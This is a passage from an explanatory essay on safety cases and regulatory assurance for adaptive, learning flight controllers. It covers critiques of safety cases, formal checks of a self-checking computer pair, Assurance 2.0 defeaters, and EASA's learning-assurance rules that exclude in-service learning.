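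In June 2026 the British nuclear regulator, ONR, reprinted the Review's list of shortcomings in a new guide for its inspectors. ONR warns them about cases that reflect a "good news culture" and rely on unchallenged expert judgement. It also expects whoever writes a case for a novel system to show, from research and development, why they understand how that system behaves. This is the hardest requirement for an adaptive controller, and a complete set of records would not meet it.

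### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks even a well-made safety case can mislead. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She argues that starting from the conclusion that the system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She also objects to developers writing the case after they have finished the design, when they can no longer easily change it in response to the findings.

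Leveson went further and wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. He had helped to regulate the North Sea after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, so he was defending a system he had worked on. But he conceded that it is hard to credit safety cases with preventing accidents, and that major accidents are too rare to separate the effect of safety cases from other influences, a difficulty that also applies to Leveson's claim.

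He agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias, and argued that the remedy is a well-qualified regulator who challenges each case rigorously. He also pointed out that prescriptive rules contain a hidden argument that anyone who follows them will be safe, which Jacklin doubted. Peter Wilkinson thought rules worked for American nuclear submarines because one organisation ran a fleet of similar vessels, whereas offshore platforms vary too much for rules to work as well. Adaptive controllers also vary widely, so they are more like the platforms.

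Matthew Squair (2014), an engineer, wrote in a mailing-list discussion that he would trust safety cases more if they included arguments that the system might be unsafe and had to pass "pitiless" reviews by people with no stake in the result. Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), warned that a badly flawed safety case doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because some systems with bad arguments turn out to be acceptably safe. A reviewer who finds that the case for an adaptive controller fails to support its claim has good reason to withhold approval but has learned little about how the controller will fly.

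### What researchers have found

Nobody has shown by controlled comparison that safety cases make systems safer. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) examined 12 uses of assurance cases and reviewed the methods for evaluating such cases. Assurance cases include safety cases as well as arguments about other properties, such as security. Their later report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), draws on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners to list seven claimed benefits and the evidence for and against each. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, still found little empirical evidence of benefit. They are from the University of York, which also produced the argument patterns for adaptive control, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

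*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, provides better evidence that real safety cases contain bad arguments. Two reviewers searched three published cases independently, then agreed on which of their findings were fallacies.

| Safety case | Amount reviewed | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
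| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 (one withdrawn) |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the first case, the authors claimed to have direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. They gave four premises, but three were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. Specifying training doesn't show that its design is valid, just as completing an activity doesn't show that an aircraft is safe. In the third case, the authors argued that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was, but they overlooked aircraft crossing from one region to another.

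The three cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and the two European ones were preliminary. The disagreement between the reviewers may be more useful. In the first case they shared only four findings, partly because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring error. Even so, one careful reader could easily miss a flaw that another would catch.

A regulator may not be able to avoid this by calculating how much confidence a case deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 ways of doing so and found that nine could give implausible answers. For the other three, they had no worked example to reproduce or adapt.

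One method scores how far the evidence supports a claim, from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about each, and got a score of 0.801. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable, because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one entry, the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

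In another method, doubt about whether the hazard list was complete barely affected the result. With 99.9 per cent confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 90.0 per cent confidence that the system was safe. With 0.1 per cent confidence in the list, it still gave 86.4 per cent. If an assessor used such a figure as the probability that software is fault-free, the error would carry into the survival formula, where it could be mistaken for a careful statistical result.

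Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the 12 methods works well on average, although one might despite some bad results. They don't claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They worry that people will trust a weak safety case because it comes with a precise number.

### Two computers and three missing assumptions

Checking the logic of an argument is more promising. Rushby demonstrates this with a common arrangement called a self-checking pair, in an example loosely based on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600. Two identical computers each calculate a command from the same sensor reading. A checker passes on the first computer's command and raises a fault flag if the two commands ever differ. The claim is that, until the flag is raised, the command is the one a fault-free computer would have sent.

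Rushby described the pair in an abstract model that does not specify what the computers control and lets either produce any wrong value at any time. He then used an automated tool that considers every possible sequence of events. Whenever a claim was false, the tool produced a counterexample, and he added an assumption to exclude it. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration. The true reading is 6 and the correct command is half the reading, so the pair should send 3.

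| Counterexample | With numbers | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both computers fail in the same way | Both read 6 and send 5 | When both are faulty, their outputs differ |
| They receive different readings, and a fault makes their outputs agree | One reads 6 and wrongly sends 4; the other reads 8 and correctly sends 4 | When they receive different inputs, their outputs differ |
| Both receive the same wrong reading | Both read 8 and send 4 | When they receive the same input, it is the correct one |

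The flag stays down in all three examples. The tool completed the proof with all three assumptions, and leaving out any one of them produces a counterexample. An engineer writing the argument in prose might have said only that the two computers fail independently, but the three assumptions give the safety team more specific work. For the first, they have to look for causes that could affect both computers. For the second, they can have the checker compare the inputs as well, and for the third, they have to study the component that distributes the sensor data.

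The tool can't determine whether any of these assumptions is true, or find assumptions about things the model leaves out. Rushby had already proved, using only the first assumption, that the flag would catch a fault in either computer. He found the other two because he then decided to model how the sensor data reach the computers. Separate power supplies also matter, and he notes that engineers must deal with these outside the model.

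The proof also assumes that the control law is sound. If both computers correctly run a bad control law, their matching outputs count as correct in the model. Two copies of an adaptive controller that learn the same dangerous gains from the same data would therefore pass every comparison.

In February 2005, an A340-600 flying from Hong Kong to London had a fuel emergency and diverted to Amsterdam. Rushby recounts that the aircraft had two fuel computers, each containing a self-checking pair, and that the healthier computer was supposed to take control. Instead, the system chose one that could not transmit its commands. A proof about one pair would not have covered the choice between the two computers. For the same reason, Rushby thinks that if engineers derive a monitor from a safety case, the most likely flaw is that the case is wrong and the monitor correctly checks the wrong things.

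### Looking for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines this kind of logical check with a search for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of an argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This usually requires an extra premise, or side condition, explaining why the step is valid. For example, the step from "we have controlled every hazard on the list" to "we have controlled every hazard" needs the side condition that the list is complete. Writing this condition down lets a reviewer ask for evidence of it.

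The people writing the case then look for defeaters and record them in it. They can refute a defeater with evidence, change the design or the claim to remove it, or accept it as a remaining doubt. They must then judge whether the remaining doubts are tolerable, both individually and together. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) sets the demanding standard that the argument be "indefeasible", meaning that the people making it are sure no new information would change their conclusion. Nobody can prove that they have met this standard, because the list of defeaters, like the list of hazards, could be incomplete.

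Software can help with the search. NCC Group's *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (2024) presents tools for Assurance 2.0 that translate a case into formal logic, so that a program can look for gaps and contradictions. In 2024 Usman Gohar and colleagues asked language models to suggest defeaters for the safety cases of two systems. The models found known defeaters and some plausible new ones, so they are useful for extending a list of defeaters but not for showing that the list is complete.

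In 2025 Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to safety cases for advanced AI systems and used language models as a panel of experts to estimate confidence in individual claims. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought the attempt could improve a case. Agreement within such a panel may mean little if the models share blind spots, much as two identical computers can agree on a wrong command.

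### From good practice to a safe controller

The same method can test the argument Jacklin had in mind. Its premise is that the survey aircraft's developers followed every recommended practice, and its conclusion is that the aircraft's adaptive controller is safe. The table lists the main defeaters.

| Defeater | What could answer it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The records show that the team ran the checks, but not what they found | The results, including failures and how the team resolved them | Product |
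| The practices were designed for software that doesn't learn | Trials showing that they find faults planted in adaptive controllers, or a long service record | Both |
| The team missed a hazard | A separate search by pilots, maintainers and outside engineers, with reasons for every hazard they rejected | Process |
| The requirements are wrong, as they were for MCAS | Trials with realistic failures, alarms and operators | Product |
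| After months of learning, the controller has gains that nobody tested | A proof covering every permitted gain, or tests showing that the gains reset before each flight | Product |
| The model of the aircraft leaves out something important, such as actuator lag | Comparisons between the model's predictions and flight data | Product |
| The damage is unlike anything the team simulated | No complete answer; the developer can narrow the claim to the damage covered | None |

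More good practice would help most with the missed hazard, but even there it could only make an omission less likely. Most of the other answers depend on evidence about what the controller does. A developer who supplied all that evidence would no longer need to infer safety from good practice, because the proofs and results would support the safety claim directly and process evidence would supplement them.

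Some doubts will remain, but they are easier to tolerate in a controller that takes over only when the survey aircraft would otherwise crash than in one that flies it all the time.

Small doubts also add up. If a case has 50 doubts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of hiding a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one does could be as high as one in 20. Those figures would be guesses, so an authority might do better to ask the developer to remove the worst doubts than to argue about the total.

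## What do regulators accept for learning systems now?

The European regulator's planned rules and the main industry standard for machine learning in aviation both exclude learning in service. They would accept networks that developers train beforehand and then freeze, at first only where a failure would do limited harm. Neither was final in autumn 2026. Both rely on learning assurance, which includes directly measuring what a learned component does. This partly answers Jacklin's doubt, but the measurements apply only to the version that engineers tested.

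### Where the rules stand

EASA's concept papers describe the evidence it expects but are not binding. In Issue 2, from March 2024, EASA asks developers to confirm that their system cannot learn online, and states that it will not accept applications that do "at this stage". It also limits how critical a learned component may be. Developers may not use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, at Levels A and B, the two strictest. They may use unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, only at Level D. EASA explains that some of the methods for showing compliance at the strictest levels are not yet available.

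In November 2025, EASA took the first step towards binding rules by issuing a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. The notice responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA said in a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers would train offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. According to AVweb, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

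In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 for comment (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be remote or absent. Neither addition implies that a system may learn in service. A developer can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before first flight. Advanced automation concerns how much authority the software has, not whether it keeps changing.

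SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing the industry standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. Their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft limited to non-adaptive machine learning, trained offline by supervised learning, up to Level C. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October of that year EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The page also lists a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, so the first edition will probably not cover that technique.

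The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates offline learning ("learned AI") from online learning ("learning AI") and favours gaining experience step by step, but it is only a plan and does not provide a means of approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify uses such as autonomous flight control.

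The survey aircraft's controller would exceed three of the limits in Issue 2. It learns in service. Its failure could bring the aircraft down on people, so it might well need Level A or B. Finally, Issue 2 covers only systems that a person can override at any time, but a remote operator could hardly follow, let alone correct, a controller that has a second or two to stop a roll.

### Learning assurance, step by step

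Engineers can't trace the weights of a trained network to requirements as they can with code, so EASA uses learning assurance instead. The first part of EASA's definition extends development assurance to errors in the learning process. Under the second part, the learned component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", must generalise (work on data it has not seen before), and must be robust (keep working when its inputs are slightly disturbed).

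For example, the developers of a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft first define its operating domain, perhaps daylight flight below 10,000 feet with at least five kilometres of visibility. They then define a more detailed domain for the network, which adds image features such as brightness and blur from vibration. This second domain can be narrower than the first if the network works well enough in only part of the operating domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains and proposes a standard table for doing so.

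Next, the developers specify how accurate the images and labels must be, and keep records that trace each image to its source. They also have to show that the data are complete, meaning that they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning that they occur in the right proportions. They can check completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Six parameters split into ten bands each give a million boxes, so 100,000 images would leave at least nine in ten empty. Some empty boxes will be combinations that never occur or don't matter. EASA expects that deciding which gaps are acceptable will usually take extensive expert judgement.

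Developers divide the data into three sets. They train the network on one, use another to compare versions during training, and keep the third for the final tests. For safety-related systems, the test set must not share any examples with the other two. Ideally, the test set consists of real data, with artificial examples added for conditions near or beyond the edge of the flight envelope.

Before training starts, developers document the type of network, the learning algorithm and the level of error they will accept, and confirm that the system cannot learn online. After training, they measure the network's performance on the reserved test data. They then convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, since the conversion can alter its outputs. Safety engineers must assess any new requirements that emerge during this process. Once the system is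 in service, the operator and developer record its performance and look for drift, which occurs when operating conditions no longer resemble the training data.

| Step | Main evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating domain | Documented ranges and expert reviews | Process |
| Collect, label and divide the data | Source records, label checks and counts of examples across the domain | Process |
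| Train the network | Records of design choices, settings and acceptance limits | Process |
| Verify the trained network | Error rates on the reserved data and results of robustness tests | Product |
| Install it on the aircraft's computer | Repeated tests of the installed version, supported by DO-178C records | Both |
| Monitor it in service | Recorded performance and investigations of unexpected behaviour | Product |

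The count of images per box in the second row measures what went into the network, not what the network does. Developers could do everything in the first three rows perfectly and still produce a network that misses small aircraft against cloud. The tests in the fourth row might reveal this if the test images include such cases.

Learning assurance is therefore more than the collection of good practices that Jacklin feared. The joint committee's slides even describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at agreed thresholds. The choice of threshold is then very important, and it has to come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. A network that meets a badly chosen threshold can still be unsafe, like the spoiler software at Warsaw, which met its specification.

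### How much the tests can show

EASA also asks for quantified limits on generalisation, meaning a guarantee of how much worse the network could perform in operation than it did in development. Issue 2 gives a classical formula for this:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complex a pattern this kind of model can fit. With d = 10,000, which is small for a neural network, and δ = 0.05, developers would need about 1.2 billion training examples to keep the gap below one percentage point. EASA concedes that for large models the formula often gives useless answers unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

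Developers can get a much better guarantee from the test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 test examples are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one, however complex the network is. The examples have to be independent and typical of operation, so 15,000 consecutive frames from one flight would not qualify.

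This is still modest evidence by aviation standards. If the network got all 15,000 examples right, the developers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it errs on fewer than one image in 5,000. At ten images a second, that allows about seven errors an hour. A traffic detector can tolerate this if other software follows each object over many images, so a single missed image does no harm. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by the regulator EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such systems, covers this kind of tracking and runtime monitoring for unfamiliar images. EASA also expects that developers will not always be able to explain or verify a network fully, and asks them to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

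The Hoeffding guarantee holds only for a network that was fixed before the test. The survey aircraft's controller might update its gains 50 times a second, producing 180,000 untested versions an hour.

For a simple controller, a modern flight computer might be able to store the test set and repeat the tests after each update, which would catch some bad updates. But if the computer keeps adjusting the gains until they pass, the test examples become part of the training and are no longer independent. The larger problem is that nobody can prepare a test set for the damage the aircraft has just suffered. A controller's commands also affect what it measures next, so its performance on a fixed list of examples would not show whether it can fly the aircraft.

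When an aircraft learns in flight, it carries out the steps in the middle of the table without people. It collects whatever data the flight provides, trains on them and installs the result at once. Nobody checks the coverage, sets any data aside or compares the new version with the old one. In its slides, the committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which makes sense only if the model stays the same.

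### The first projects

EASA already applies the concept papers to certification projects before the final rules are in place, according to its AI roadmap. It does this through special conditions, which are requirements written for a feature that the existing rules don't cover. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. It is not clear whether this happened. In a paper for an aviation conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) said AI for assisting aircrew was being explored, and mentioned no approved system.

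The projects so far provide little evidence about flight control. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses including detecting traffic, runways, drone obstacles and debris, inspecting aircraft, and managing the flow of air traffic. Most involve recognising things in images, and none adjusts the gains of a flight controller. An approval for one of these systems would show that learning assurance can work in practice for a frozen network, but it would not provide the track record that adaptive controllers lack.

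Regulators seem a long way from giving the software more authority. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flying school, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve systems that cooperate with people, or that act alone under human safeguards, before 2035. For systems with no human override, the expected date is 2050. These dates could easily be wrong in either direction, given how quickly AI has advanced. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

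Military authorities have more freedom, because the European civil rules don't apply to military flying and armed forces decide for themselves which aircraft are fit to fly. Under the American military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a designated official can formally accept a known risk, with more senior officials deciding on more serious risks. A commander can therefore approve a few flights over an empty range with a safety pilot on board, as in the X-62A programme, on evidence that wouldn't justify carrying passengers. Such flights can provide valuable data, but the approval shows only that somebody judged the risk worth taking for that purpose.

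### Caution, or a missing method?

There are good reasons to read the exclusions as ordinary caution. EASA uses phrases such as "at this stage", promises to revisit the limits as experience grows, and has widened the scope of its guidance with each issue. The joint committee says that its limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and it plans a second edition covering more techniques. Aviation has often introduced new technology gradually, and it would be odd for a regulator to start with the hardest case.

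This explanation fits some exclusions better than others. A network at Level A would go through the same steps as one at Level C, but with stricter evidence. Experience at Level C and better methods could therefore lead to approval at Level A, and the FAA is already exploring that in its 2026 study of a runway alignment system. Reinforcement learning also fits the existing steps if developers freeze the system after training.

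Online learning does not fit what regulators now accept, and years of good results from frozen networks would not change that. EUROCAE's list of planned documents includes the study of reinforcement learning but nothing on learning in service. EASA says it refuses online learning because the current guidance does not address it. Developers therefore have no agreed method to follow, although EASA does not say the problem can't be solved. The gap is partly the lack of a way to verify every version a system could learn, rather than only the version tested. A proof that covers every permitted gain would do this for a healthy aircraft, and a runtime monitor would reduce the need for such verification.

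However, Issue 2 could limit the benefit of a monitor. It states that developers should not reduce the assurance level of items inside a learned component. On a strict reading, they could not develop an adaptive controller to Level C even with a Level A monitor around it, so they would lose the saving that makes the arrangement attractive.

The draft of Issue 3 may be more flexible. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of its opening chapters by the blogger mefby, describes a "net safety benefit" rule. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A rescue controller is meant to provide such a benefit, but the rule would not lower its level if a fault could also crash a healthy aircraft. The blog also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service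 to gather data. If the system does this without acting, the approach would suit a traffic detector, because engineers can compare its warnings with the traffic that was really there. They would learn less about a controller, because its commands would never move the aircraft.

It is also unclear what the exclusion covers. Waller's slides define machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. The single-gain controller in the stability proof fits that description, although its learning rule is one line long. But an ordinary autopilot may also contain an integrator, which adjusts the command based on the sum of past errors, and nobody treats that as machine learning. A developer whose controller varies one gain within proven limits could reasonably argue that the gain is just another stored value in conventional software. That would be much harder to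 argue for a neural network with thousands of changing weights.

For the modest uses that Rushby favours, a developer may not need to win that argument. An operator could record how each aircraft flies, calculate better trim settings on the ground, verify them, and install them as a controlled change. The aircraft would still improve with experience, but perhaps once a month instead of 50 times a second. This approach wouldn't help the survey aircraft with a broken wing, which has to adapt during the flight.
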